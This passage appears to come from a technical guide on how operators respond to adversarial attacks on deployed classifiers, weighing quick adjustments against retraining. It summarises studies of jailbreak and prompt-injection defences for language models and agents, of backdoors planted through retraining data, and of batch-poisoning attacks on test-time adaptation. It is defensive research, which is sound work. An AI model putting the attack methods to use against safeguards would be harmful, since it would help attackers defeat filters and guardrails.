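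Later work supports the objection about computation. Arce and colleagues tested mainly their training-based defences because the reactive ones required so much computation. An operator can limit the extra computation by using a reactive defence only on suspicious inputs. If the defence takes 50 times as long as the ordinary model and the operator uses it on the most suspicious 5% of messages, the average computation per message rises to about 3.5 times the original amount. But an attack that doesn't look suspicious will avoid the defence.

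*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks for language models that avoids most of the extra computing and needs no retraining or second model. While the model writes its answer, TERM compares how widely the model's attention is spread over the preceding text with how widely it was spread while reading the prompt. If attention stays unusually diffuse, TERM shrinks or reverses the contribution of one of the model's layers. On two of the three main models tested, it stopped an average of 97.0% and 98.4% of attacks, respectively, from seven jailbreak methods. It also beat seven other inference-time defences on average and refused fewer harmless requests.

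TERM is attractive when attacks change often because it doesn't rely on a description of any particular attack, which could go out of date. Before depending on it, an operator should look for tests in which attackers design their prompts to keep attention focused, because similar tests exposed the weaknesses of the image defences.

### Models that update themselves on live data

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to each batch of new inputs without using labels. It can help with ordinary changes, such as fog or noise in photographs, but it also lets one user's inputs affect the results for others. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) shows how attackers can exploit this.

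Many image models rescale their internal values by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. A fixed model uses the average from its training data, while an adapting model uses the average of the current batch. If a harmless image produces a value of 6 in a batch with an average of 5 and a spread of 1, the rescaled value is 1. If attackers add images that raise the average to 7 while the spread stays at 1, the rescaled value becomes −1, even though the harmless image hasn't changed.

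In the experiments, 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 were enough to make the model give an innocent image a wrong label of the attacker's choice. On the largest benchmark, this worked in at least 92.8% of trials with each of six adaptation methods. With 20 malicious images and the simplest method, the error rate on all innocent images rose from 48% to 79%.

The attacker in these tests knew the model's parameters and could see the other images in the batch, and few outsiders would have that access. But attackers can send a filter large amounts of mail without it, and the Gmail attackers relied on a similar weakness in retraining.

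Wu and colleagues found partial remedies. One was to start from a model trained to withstand attacks. Another was to mix the batch average with the training average, giving the training average a weight of 0.6, and to use only the training average in the model's last few layers. Together, these changes to the averages reduced the attack's success rate by about 50% for a standard model and about 40% for a robust one, with almost no loss of accuracy, but adding more malicious images could still defeat them. Adapting to each input separately removes the problem but usually works less well than adapting to a batch. For a filter under attack, updating on unchecked live data seems the riskiest of the six adjustments, because the attackers control the change that the model adapts to.

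### Switching to another model

An operator who keeps several different models may find that one of them already withstands the new attack. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of model for classifying time series, such as recordings of human movement. It uses a database of how 14 kinds of model perform on different datasets, both clean and under seven attacks. When new data arrive, the system checks them for signs of an attack, assigns any attack to one of two broad groups, and finds the most similar dataset in the database. It then selects the three kinds of model that did best on that dataset.

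Averaged over clean, partly attacked and fully attacked data, the chosen model came within about 2 percentage points of the best of the 14. The paper reports 77.68% less computation than training and testing all 14, although its figures for the three cases average 76.67%. The system still has to train its three candidates on the new data so, like any retraining, it needs labelled examples and time.

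The system recognised 40 of 42 fully attacked datasets but classified one of the six clean datasets as attacked. Even a good choice among existing models may not be robust. On one dataset of hand gestures, attacks still succeeded against the chosen model 42.9% of the time. Every test attack used one of the seven methods already in the database, so the results don't show how the system would handle a new one.

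A filter's operator can switch to another stored model without any training, and can choose one by running them all on the 24 missed attacks and a sample of legitimate mail. If a model catches 18 of the 24, its true catch rate could be from about 53% to 90%, so the operator should check the chosen model on newly labelled attacks before relying on it. Having a person approve each switch is also safer, because attackers who learn how automatic switching works could trigger a switch to whichever model they find easiest to fool.

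## Retraining the model to withstand the new attack

If a model misses attacks even without their disguise, the operator has to retrain it. Retraining can also teach a model to recognise disguised messages directly. The obvious method is to add correctly labelled examples of the new attack to the training data, but the operator in the running example has only 24, and a filter's training set may hold a million emails. Adversarial training makes up for the shortage by creating attacked examples during training.

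### Training against the worst manipulation

An operator who can write the new manipulation as a program can apply it to every stored attack. If the filter blocked 1,600 attacks a day before the change, one month supplies 48,000 messages to alter. Most messages allow many alterations, and adversarial training uses whichever version the current model handles worst:

min_θ Σ_i max_{x' ∈ B(x_i)} L(θ; x', y_i)

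Here θ denotes the model's parameters, x_i is a training example and y_i is its label. B(x_i) is the set of manipulated versions of x_i the operator wants the model to withstand. L is the loss, usually the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

Training alternates between searching for the version of each example with the highest loss and updating the parameters to lower the loss on those versions. The highest-loss versions change as the model learns, so the search has to run again on every pass through the data. For an email to which an attacker can add one of 54 words, the search can try every version, of which there are at most 55. For images, the search follows the model's gradients, and each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary update. A ten-step search therefore makes training take roughly eleven times as long.

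The model learns to withstand only what is in B(x_i). If the operator includes added words but not invisible characters, the retrained filter may be no better against invisible characters than before. But including every conceivable manipulation lowers the model's accuracy to protect against attacks that nobody uses.

### Averaging over an uncertain attacker

Suppose 90% of attackers misspell words and 10% insert invisible characters, and an operator must choose between two versions of the filter. Version A estimates a 95% probability that a misspelled attack is hostile, but only 40% for an attack with invisible characters. Version B estimates 70% for both. An operator using adversarial training would choose B, because its worst-case log loss is lower. But A has the lower average loss across these attackers, at 0.14 compared with 0.36 for B. B has the lower average loss only if more than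 about 35% of attackers use invisible characters.

The proactive defence of Arce and colleagues uses an average of this kind. It takes the adversarial channel p(x'|x, θ), which gives the probability of each manipulated version, and computes the chance of the correct label over all of them:

p(y_i|x_i, θ) = Σ p(y_i|x', θ) p(x'|x_i, θ)

The sum runs over the manipulated versions x'. Multiplying these chances over all training examples, and then by a prior p(θ), gives a score for every possible parameter setting. The defence keeps all the settings, weighting each in proportion to its score. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which the channel always produces the worst version, the prior is flat, and only the highest-scoring setting is kept.

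Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a neural network, so Arce and colleagues approximate it by variational inference. They give each parameter a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. Each update draws a parameter setting, draws an attacked version of each example from the channel, and computes the log probability the model gives to the correct label. It then adjusts the means and spreads to increase this log probability minus a penalty for moving away from the prior.

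The exact objective contains the log of an average over attacks, which is hard to estimate from a few samples. Arce and colleagues instead use the average of the logs, which is never larger. If the model gives the correct label a 90% chance under one attack and 10% under another equally likely one, the log of the average is −0.69 but the average of the logs is −1.20. The substitution makes training more cautious by lowering the score of a model that neglects one attack, which moves the method part of the way back towards training for the worst case.

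Prediction is as cheap as before because the model has learned to label attacked inputs as they arrive. It doesn't have to work out what the original was, so it needs neither the channel nor the stored training examples, and all the extra computation happens before release. (A Bayesian model still averages over several parameter settings, but it would do that without the defence too.)

Arce and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with attackers who could search for 50 steps:

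| Training or defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial training, one-step attacks | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| One-step attacks plus random noise, half the images clean | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| The same, with no clean images | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Mixture of attack types | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Offline reactive defence | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Online reactive defence | 0.89 | 0.81 |

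The comparison with adversarial training is too favourable, because the baseline trained on one-step attacks and the usual method searches for longer. The mixture also included attacks of the type used in the test. The reactive defences did best under attack but lost accuracy on clean images. For an operator, the most useful result may be that leaving out clean examples cut accuracy on clean images from 0.96 to 0.84, and to 0.59 when a neural network generated the attacks.

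### Adding one attack at a time

Attackers don't reveal all their methods at once, and training from scratch after each new attack takes a long time. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, instead fine-tune the deployed model, which means continuing its training briefly on the new attack. They set a looser limit on the loss during a grace period after a new attack appears, and a stricter one once the model has had time to adapt.

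Fine-tuning on a new attack can destroy robustness to old ones, a problem known as forgetting. Dai and colleagues prove a bound on how differently a model can do against two attacks:

loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M(d_1 + d_2) + D

Here d_1 and d_2 are the average distances by which each attack, at its worst, can move the model's raw output scores. M limits how fast the loss changes with those scores, and D allows for sampling error. If neither attack can move the scores far, a model that withstands one must do nearly as well against the other. Dai and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss:

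λ × average over examples of max_{x'} ‖h(x') − h(x_i)‖

where h gives the model's scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training computes the penalty only for the attack in use, so it holds down one of the two distances and leaves the other free. Whether old robustness survives is therefore a matter for experiment.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The model first learned to withstand small changes to the image as a whole (ℓ2). It then met warping, tiny changes to every pixel (ℓ∞) and shifts in colour, in that order. Each round of fine-tuning also replayed the known attacks, choosing more often those that the model was handling badly. The columns for single attacks give percentages of images classified correctly, and "all four" counts an image only if the model gets it right under every attack:

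| Stage | Penalty | ℓ2 | Warping | ℓ∞ | Colour | All four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on ℓ2 | No | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| | Yes | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 | 17.2 |
| After warping | No | 57.9 | 54.3 | 14.4 | 51.1 | 13.8 | 2.4 |
| | Yes | 59.2 | 65.1 | 15.4 | 63.3 | 15.3 | 3.5 |
| After ℓ∞ | No | 67.3 | 48.1 | 33.4 | 62.5 | 28.6 | 2.3 |
| | Yes | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | 72.2 | 35.5 | 2.9 |
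| After colour | No | 68.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 68.1 | 29.4 | 2.3 |
| | Yes | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 | 3.4 |

With the penalty, the model withstood all four attacks on 31.3% of images when it had been trained on only one of them. Three rounds of fine-tuning raised that only to 34.9%. Most of the benefit came from the first training run, which an operator has to do before any alarm. The round of fine-tuning on warping attacks also more than halved accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, which the defender hadn't yet encountered. Retraining against one attack can therefore make a model more vulnerable to another, and tests on known attacks would not reveal this.

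Replay mattered at least as much as the penalty. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on only the newest attack, accuracy against warping fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after the ℓ∞ round and to 3.9% after the colour round. With the penalty but no replay, it fell from 61.5% to 47.3% and then to 25.8%.

Training from scratch on all four attacks gave these results:

| Method | Clean images | Average over attacks | All four | Total hours |
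|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst attack for each image | 84.3 | 54.2 | 37.4 | 61.1 |
| From scratch, average of all attacks | 87.8 | 54.5 | 30.4 | 51.6 |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 86.3 | 54.3 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| Fine-tuning with replay and penalty | 87.6 | 58.9 | 34.9 | 26.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the worst attack, no penalty | 83.6 | 57.7 | 36.0 | 26.8 |

Fine-tuning with the penalty took half as long as the two slow methods but twice as long as random sampling. After an alarm, though, the operator has to wait only for the latest round, which took 3.4 hours. Training from scratch gave better results on the other two image collections that Dai and colleagues tried. They do not settle which approach is best in general.

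### Weekly retraining against jailbreaks

In those image experiments, the researchers chose the order of the attacks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, instead followed jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online between February and December 2023. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, all dated. It is still partly simulated, because the researchers randomly sampled about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 templates on one website, drawing popular and fast-rising templates more often, and added the harmful requests themselves.

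A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues compared two ways of retraining it. People could label every new prompt correctly, or the detector could label the prompts itself and learn from its own answers. They also varied how much correctly labelled data the detector started with. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks caught when the detector flags 0.3% of harmless prompts:

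| Retraining | One month of initial data, true labels | One month, own labels | One week, true labels | One week, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Weekly | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.3 |
| Monthly | – | – | 99.8 | 95.6 |
| Every two months | – | – | 99.6 | 95.5 |

After a month of true labels, retraining the detector on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on human ones. Even with only 0.1% of harmless prompts flagged, weekly retraining on either kind of label caught 99.7% of attacks, while the fixed detector caught 95.8%. Monthly retraining on the detector's own labels also reached 99.7% in the last month of data. After only one week of true labels, retraining on its own labels was much less reliable, and doing it less often made it worse. When the detector was retrained on true labels, how often it was retrained hardly mattered.

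Self-labelling works only while the model still detects most of the new attacks. The filter in the running example no longer does. It passes 1,200 attacks a day, so self-labelling would add 36,000 attacks a month to the training data as legitimate mail. Piet and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they tested their detector on two automated attacks missing from the dataset. It caught 10% of the successful prompts from one and 14% from the other.

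The paper proposes a separate monitor for such cases. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and checks how many kinds of harm result. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the same unfamiliar attacks, though it is less accurate on familiar ones. An operator could use it to find examples for people to label.

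Two ways to save computation had drawbacks. With 1% of harmless prompts flagged, a detector retrained on only the half of the data it was least sure about had a catch rate of 97.8%, compared with 99.8% when retrained on all the data and 98.0% when never retrained. TinyLlama, a smaller model, improved by only about one percentage point when retrained on its own labels. Except for the main comparison, Piet and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of a point or less may be chance. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

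### New types of web attack

When attackers introduce new types of attack, correct labels for the new data are not enough if the operator discards the old data. In *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems*, Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for security logs that checks itself daily against examples labelled by analysts and retrains if its score falls below 90%. They trained it on normal traffic and three types of web attack, then introduced three more, including password guessing.

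They measured performance by F1. If precision P is the share of alarms that are correct and recall R is the share of attacks caught, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector that catches 90% of attacks but is right in only half of its alarms has an F1 of 0.64. The scores here are averages over the classes:

| Test data | Original model | Retrained on new data only | Retrained on old and new data |
|---|---|---|---|
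| Original attack types | 0.905 | – | 0.817 |
| New attack types | 0.465 | 0.779 | 0.784 |
| Held-out data with all six types | 0.596 | 0.695 | 0.811 |

Only the last row measures recovery on data kept out of training. The original model scored 0.596 on that data. Retraining on everything raised the score by 0.215, to 0.811, and retraining on the new data alone raised it by 0.099. Comparing 0.811 with 0.465 would overstate the gain, because those scores come from different data.

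Keeping the original attacks in the training set did not fully preserve the model's performance on them, and its score fell by 0.088. Alboushy and colleagues attribute the drop to the broader mix, which gives each original type less weight. They suggest reserving a fixed share of each training batch for old examples or giving those examples more weight. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (Ahsan and Liu, 2026) reports a more severe case, in which adversarial training fixed one new manipulation but sharply reduced performance on several real types of attack.

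The retraining rule also has a flaw. A model that scores 0.811 is still below the 90% limit, so the system would retrain every day with little new to learn from. A rule that compares the model with its score at release would avoid this loop. The scores are probably higher than they would be in a real service, because each type of attack came from a single recorded session.

### Training data that attackers supply

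Retraining gives attackers a chance to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model accept anything containing it. They can do this without falsifying any labels, by putting the pattern into harmless inputs that the operator then collects as examples of new legitimate traffic. After the retraining, they can add the same pattern to hostile inputs.

In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on a detector of malicious network traffic. They put a pattern into 5% of the harmless training examples. In the eight cases they kept for study, adding the pattern to malicious samples got 77% to 86% of them past the model. The models' accuracy on ordinary test data stayed between 97.2% and 99.5%, so all eight would have passed a test on clean data.

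Planted examples are also hard to detect by how unfamiliar they look, because genuine new traffic is unfamiliar too. An existing tool for finding backdoored inputs made errors on 32% of familiar samples but on 72% when the test used a kind of traffic the model hadn't seen in training. Yudin and colleagues add increasing amounts of noise to each input and measure how far the model's output moves, because they expect noise to break the hidden pattern. In one test, the output moved by about 225% for poisoned inputs, 150% for unfamiliar harmless ones and 25% to 75% for familiar ones. The method needs a model that already contains the backdoor, so an operator could use it to check a retrained model before release but not to clean the data before retraining.

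The operator can also take simpler precautions, such as limiting how many training examples come from any one sender, having a second person check the labels of a random sample, and leaving out messages that arrived only through user reports. None of these stops a patient attacker with many accounts, but they make it harder to reach a share like 5%.

### When attackers adapt again

Attackers can also target the retrained model, even if it is clean and well trained. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that frequent retraining can itself be a defence, because it makes the attackers' knowledge out of date. They retrained three network intrusion detectors every day on a random sample of all the data so far, without any attacked examples. Attacks based on the current day's model sharply reduced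 the accuracy of all three, but models retrained one or two days later stayed above 90% accuracy against attacks based on the same knowledge.

The test lasted only three days, under the assumption that attackers need at least a day to prepare. That may be true of someone who must reconstruct a network detector, but it is less likely for spam, because someone using a phishing kit such as TheMailer needs to know only which messages get through, not the model's parameters. The experiment also shows that replaying the attacks that beat the old model can be a misleading release test, because a new model may do very well on them and still fail against attacks designed for it.

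### Tests before release

A retrained filter should pass five tests, all on data that played no part in training. The pass marks below are examples for the running filter:

| Test | Data | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| New attack | 50 missed attacks found after the training data was complete | Catches at least 45 |
| Old attacks | 300 stored attacks of each known type, all of which the current filter catches | Misses none, or at most a few of any type |
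| Legitimate mail | One day's passed messages, run through both models | Blocks no more than 100 extra legitimate messages |
| Backdoors | Stored attacks with suspicious patterns from the new training data pasted in | Catch rate stays the same |
| Adaptive attack | New attacks by testers who can query the retrained model | Needs clearly more effort to beat than the current filter |

Collecting 50 new missed attacks from the daily sample takes about four days. If the retrained filter catches 45 of them, its true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. One day would supply only 12, and even if the filter caught them all, a true rate of 78% would still be plausible. An operator in a hurry could release the filter on that evidence and keep testing it. Attacks that the operator generated with the training program don't count towards this test, because they can't show whether the program imitates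 the real attackers correctly.

The operator needs to measure the new model's catch rate separately for each type of old attack. If the catch rate for a type that makes up 5% of attacks falls from 90% to 30%, the overall rate drops by only three points. If the new model catches all 300 test examples of a type, the operator can be fairly confident that it misses at most 1% of that type. It is also worth applying several known manipulations to the same message and counting it as caught only if the filter stops every version, since attackers need only one that works. Dai and colleagues do this with images.

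To compare the two models' errors on legitimate mail, the operator needs to label only messages on which they disagree. Suppose the new model blocks 1,180 of the 20,000 messages that the old one passed in a day. If 17 of a random sample of 200 from those 1,180 are legitimate, the new model wrongly blocks about 100 of them a day, with a plausible range of 60 to 140. Messages that the old model blocked and the new one passes need the same check, because they may include attacks that the filter used to stop.

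The operator can look for backdoors by listing words, links and formatting that are much more common in the new legitimate examples than in the old ones, then pasting each into attacks that the filter catches. Some innocent words will lower the filter's score a little. If adding one of the listed items lets most of the attacks through, the operator has reason to remove the examples that contain it and retrain the filter. The test can miss a backdoor that depends on an unusual combination of features, so it doesn't replace limits on where the data come from.

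The testers in the adaptive test should get the same access and time as real attackers, and should repeat the test on the current filter for comparison. Every filter will fail eventually, but if the new one fails against a trivial variation of the attack it was trained on, such as a different invisible character, the training set was too narrow.

A model that passes can start on part of the traffic, with the old one ready to take over. The operator must also use a labelled audit to measure the new rate of missed attacks, then reset the change detector to match. If the retrained filter misses 3%, a detector still set for a rise from 2% to 6% will raise an alarm about every two months even if attacks don't change further. If the filter misses 1%, the same detector would almost certainly fail to detect a return to 2%.

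## Choosing between adjustment and retraining

A retrained filter can pass all its release tests and still do more harm than the attack it stops, while an adjustment that takes very little effort can fail within days because attackers find a way around it. The choice depends on eight factors, most of which an operator can roughly estimate soon after an alarm.

### What the choice depends on

A response can save at most the harm per day multiplied by the number of days the attack is expected to last. If each missed attack does $5 of damage, the 800 extra misses in the running example add up to $4,000 a day. If the attack will be gone in two weeks, the total is $56,000, and a defence that costs more than this isn't worth building for it.

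Harm continues until a response is deployed, so the time it takes matters. Small changes can be deployed very quickly. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied a game in which players attack one another's defences with prompt injection, slipping instructions into text that a language model reads. Among defenders who came back within a week of a breach, 32% had deployed a changed defence within an hour. Later attacks of the same kind succeeded 55% of the time against defenders who changed nothing, and less often against those who made a change. Players who respond quickly may be better defenders anyway, so the change itself may explain only part of the difference.

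Retraining also needs more labelled examples than the 24 the operator has so far. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains a guardrail, a small model that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The system needs at least 30 examples of a new threat. Language models use these to write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless.

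Some attacks leave too little information in the input for either adjustment or retraining to work. In the earlier phishing example, hostile and legitimate emails had identical text, so no rule, threshold or retrained model could use it to tell them apart. The operator would have to give the filter more information about each email, such as the sender's history.

The other three criteria concern side effects. An operator pays for retraining once but pays for extra processing on every input. A defence that adds a tenth of a cent per message costs $20 a day at 20,000 messages and $20,000 a day at 20 million. Defences can also do harm by blocking legitimate inputs, and early versions often block too many. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks but refused far too many harmless requests. An updated version,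 about as robust in tests on synthetic attacks, raised refusals by only 0.38%. A rise of 0.38 percentage points would block 76 more of the filter's 20,000 messages a day.

Being able to undo a change easily matters most when the operator isn't sure the alarm is genuine. If the operator has kept the old model, going back to it can be as quick as switching off a rule, but the work that went into the new model is lost.

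### What each response costs in the running example

Suppose an adjustment costs $3,000 and takes one day to deploy, after which missed attacks and blocked legitimate mail still cause $1,800 of harm a day. Retraining costs $30,000, takes seven days and leaves $400 of harm a day. The operator can also adjust first and switch the adjustment off when the retrained filter is ready.

For an attack that lasts T more days, where T is at least seven, the total costs in dollars are:

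- doing nothing: 4,000T
- adjusting only: 5,200 + 1,800T
- retraining only: 55,200 + 400T
- adjusting, then retraining: 45,000 + 400T

The last formula includes $33,000 for the two responses, $4,000 of harm on the first day, $1,800 on each of the next six days and $400 a day after that. Adjusting and then retraining is cheaper than adjusting alone if 1,400T is more than 39,800, which is true when the attack lasts longer than about 28 days.

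The last two columns of the table show the case where attackers find a way around the adjustment after it has worked for ten days. The harm then returns to $4,000 a day unless the retrained filter is in place.

| Response | 14 days | 60 days | 14 days, adjustment fails | 60 days, adjustment fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $56,000 | $240,000 | $56,000 | $240,000 |
| Adjust only | $30,400 | $113,200 | $37,000 | $221,000 |
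| Retrain only | $60,800 | $79,200 | $60,800 | $79,200 |
| Adjust, then retrain | $50,600 | $69,000 | $50,600 | $69,000 |

For the 14-day attack, retraining alone is worse than doing nothing. Adjusting first always saves $10,200 compared with retraining alone, because it costs $3,000 in total and prevents $2,200 of harm on each of six days. So if the operator is going to retrain, it makes sense to adjust in the meantime.

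If the adjustment fails after ten days, the break-even point falls from 28 days to 18. Such a failure is realistic. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested fixed defences for language-model agents and found that one guard stopped nearly all of a fixed attack, but attackers succeeded in about one episode in three once they adapted to it. Attackers can also adapt to a retrained filter. If they beat it after ten days too, adjusting and then retraining costs $223,800 over 60 days, slightly more than adjusting alone. Retraining saves money only if attackers take much longer to get around the retrained filter.

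The operator rarely knows how long an attack will last, and an adjustment gives them time to find out. Suppose half of past campaigns lasted 10 days and half lasted 60. Adjusting and retraining immediately would cost $59,000 on average, and adjusting alone would cost $68,200. If the operator instead adjusts, waits ten days and retrains only if the attack is still going, the average falls to $53,100. Waiting helps here because an attack that outlasts the short campaigns is almost certainly a long one. If an attack is equally likely to stop on any given day, no matter how long it has lasted, the operator learns nothing about its remaining length by waiting and might as well decide at the start.

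### How sure the operator needs to be

These totals assume a real change, but an alarm may be false. Katz proposes a rule for deciding whether the evidence is strong enough:

retrain when P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

P(shift) is the probability that a change has happened, which a Bayesian detector can supply directly. The churn cost is the engineering time and computing used to retrain when nothing has changed, plus the risk that the new model is worse. The bias cost is the harm from keeping the old model after a real change, calculated as the loss per day multiplied by the number of days until the operator intervenes.

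The rule follows from comparing the expected losses with and without retraining. Let p be P(shift), C the loss from churn and B the loss from bias. An operator who doesn't retrain loses B with probability p, so the expected loss is pB. An operator who retrains loses C whether or not the change is real. Retraining is therefore better when pB > C, or p > C/B. This assumes that retraining removes all of the loss from bias. If it removes only part, B should include only that part.

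In Katz's example, the churn cost is about $1,000 and a stale model loses $500 a day. If the operator is certain of the change, retraining is worthwhile when the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. If the probability of a change is only 50%, that threshold rises to four days.

For the filter, C is $30,000. Retraining prevents $3,600 of harm a day, but only after the first seven days. For a 60-day attack, B is $190,800 and the threshold is 16%. For a 14-day attack, B is $25,200, which is less than C, so no amount of evidence would justify retraining.

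The rule leaves out the option of adjusting first. After an adjustment, retraining prevents only another $1,400 of harm a day, so the probability of a real attack needed to justify retraining rises from 16% to 40% for a 60-day attack. The adjustment costs $3,000 and prevents $28,600 of harm even in a 14-day attack, so it's worth deploying once that probability reaches about 10%, or somewhat more if it would block legitimate mail during a false alarm. If about half of alarms are false, an operator can reasonably adjust after an unconfirmed alarm and wait for the newly labelled sample before paying for retraining.

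Katz wrote the rule for forecasting models, such as those that predict hotel bookings. Travellers don't change their plans to defeat a forecast, so the rule has no term for attackers who respond to the new model. It also has no separate term for the chance that retraining against one attack weakens the model against another, which falls under the general risk in the churn cost. And it treats each decision separately, though retraining today makes retraining next month less useful.

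Rough cost estimates are enough for a first decision. Katz suggests halving and doubling each one to see whether the decision changes. If retraining costs $15,000 instead of $30,000, the break-even point falls from 28 days to 18, and at $60,000 it rises to 50. Retraining is therefore justified at all three prices if the attack will last three months, and at none of them if it will last two weeks. If the attack will last a month, the decision depends on the price, so the operator needs a better estimate of the retraining cost.

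### Forecasting whether retraining will pay

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, plan a whole series of decisions instead of one. In each period, the operator can keep the current model or train a new one. The aim is to minimise

α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. At α = 0.9, retraining once costs as much as 90% wrong predictions for one period.

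The UPF method measures the error rate of each of the operator's past models on every later batch of data. It then fits a simple regression to predict the error rate from when a model was trained, how old it is and how much the data have changed. UPF uses the regression to forecast error rates, with uncertainty ranges, for the current model and for models that haven't been trained yet. From these forecasts, it estimates the total future cost of retraining now and of waiting, including the later decisions that each would lead to. The operator retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower for retraining than for waiting, which guards against unexpectedly high costs. UPF updates the forecasts as new results come in.

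Regol and colleagues compared UPF with three drift detectors that trigger retraining whenever the data change, and with CARA, an earlier method that also weighs the cost of retraining. On data about electricity prices, the results were:

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift detector (ADWIN), strict setting | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
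| Drift detector (ADWIN), loose setting | 1.17 | 3.32 | 1.17 | 2.39 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The drift detectors triggered the same number of retrainings at both prices, which was too many when retraining was expensive and too few when it was cheap. UPF adapted to the price, but at the low price it still retrained less than half as often as the best schedule. At the high price, UPF's lead over CARA is doubtful. Neither CARA nor the best schedule retrained, so their costs should be equal, but they differ by 0.10, which is about as large as UPF's lead.

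Over a range of prices, UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on the seventh. UPF's total cost was between 0.4% and 18% lower than that of the best drift detector on each dataset. The reduction was smallest on the dataset closest to a filter's problem, where the task is to tell genuine reviews from fake ones.

UPF's main weakness for an operator under attack is that it assumes past patterns of decline will continue. A model that has lost a point of accuracy a month may keep doing so while its users' habits change slowly, but attackers can switch methods overnight. UPF also needs a history of earlier models and datasets, and the main experiments used several for each forecast. It seems better suited to planning routine updates than to deciding what to do in the week after an alarm.

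### Adjusted and retrained models on the same attacks

Very few studies test both kinds of response on the same attacks. Arce and colleagues did, using handwritten digits. Under the 50-step attack, the better reactive defence was 11 percentage points more accurate than the model retrained on a mixture of attacks, but on clean images it was 8 points less accurate.

On these figures, the better reactive defence makes fewer errors overall only if attackers have altered more than about 42% of the inputs. A spam filter might receive that high a proportion, but most systems wouldn't.

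The reactive defences also lost their lead when the attack changed. The retrained model did better against the other three attacks at the same strength:

| Attack | Retrained on a mixture | Reactive defences |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, aimed at causing errors | 0.70 | 0.77–0.81 |
| One step | 0.86 | 0.80–0.83 |
| Aimed at errors and at making the model unsure | 0.87 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Aimed only at making the model unsure | 0.94 | 0.86–0.88 |

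Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. But the retrained model also did better at every attack strength in a test that discarded the half of the inputs each model was least certain about, much like an operator sending uncertain cases to a person. On this evidence, retraining is the better long-term defence, and a reactive defence makes most sense against a strong attack on a large share of inputs, or when applied only to suspicious inputs.

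A more practical comparison is between retraining a detector and moving its threshold. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) introduces a detector that protects language-model agents from prompt injection. It scores each sentence an agent is about to read, based on the sentence itself, the surrounding text and the user's request, and deletes those that look like malicious instructions.

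They tried three thresholds. They also retrained the detector with varying shares of attacked examples, made by asking a language model to paraphrase malicious instructions. In the tests, another language model rewrote each attack over six rounds, using the results of earlier attempts. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without an attack and the percentage of attacks that succeeded, on two benchmarks:

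| Detector | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 0.5 | 57.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| Original, stricter threshold 0.25 | 59.6 | 7.3 | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| Original, looser threshold 0.75 | 59.2 | 7.5 | 23.3 | 10.3 |
| Retrained, 0.5% attacked examples | 57.1 | 6.6 | 26.7 | 8.3 |
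| Retrained, 1% attacked examples | 50.5 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| Retrained, 5% attacked examples | 41.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

On AgentDojo, moving the threshold made almost no difference, while retraining could stop every attack, but the agent then completed about a quarter fewer tasks. On AgentDyn, retraining with 1% attacked examples stopped slightly more attacks than the stricter threshold did and let the agent complete more tasks, but retraining with 5% made the agent nearly useless.

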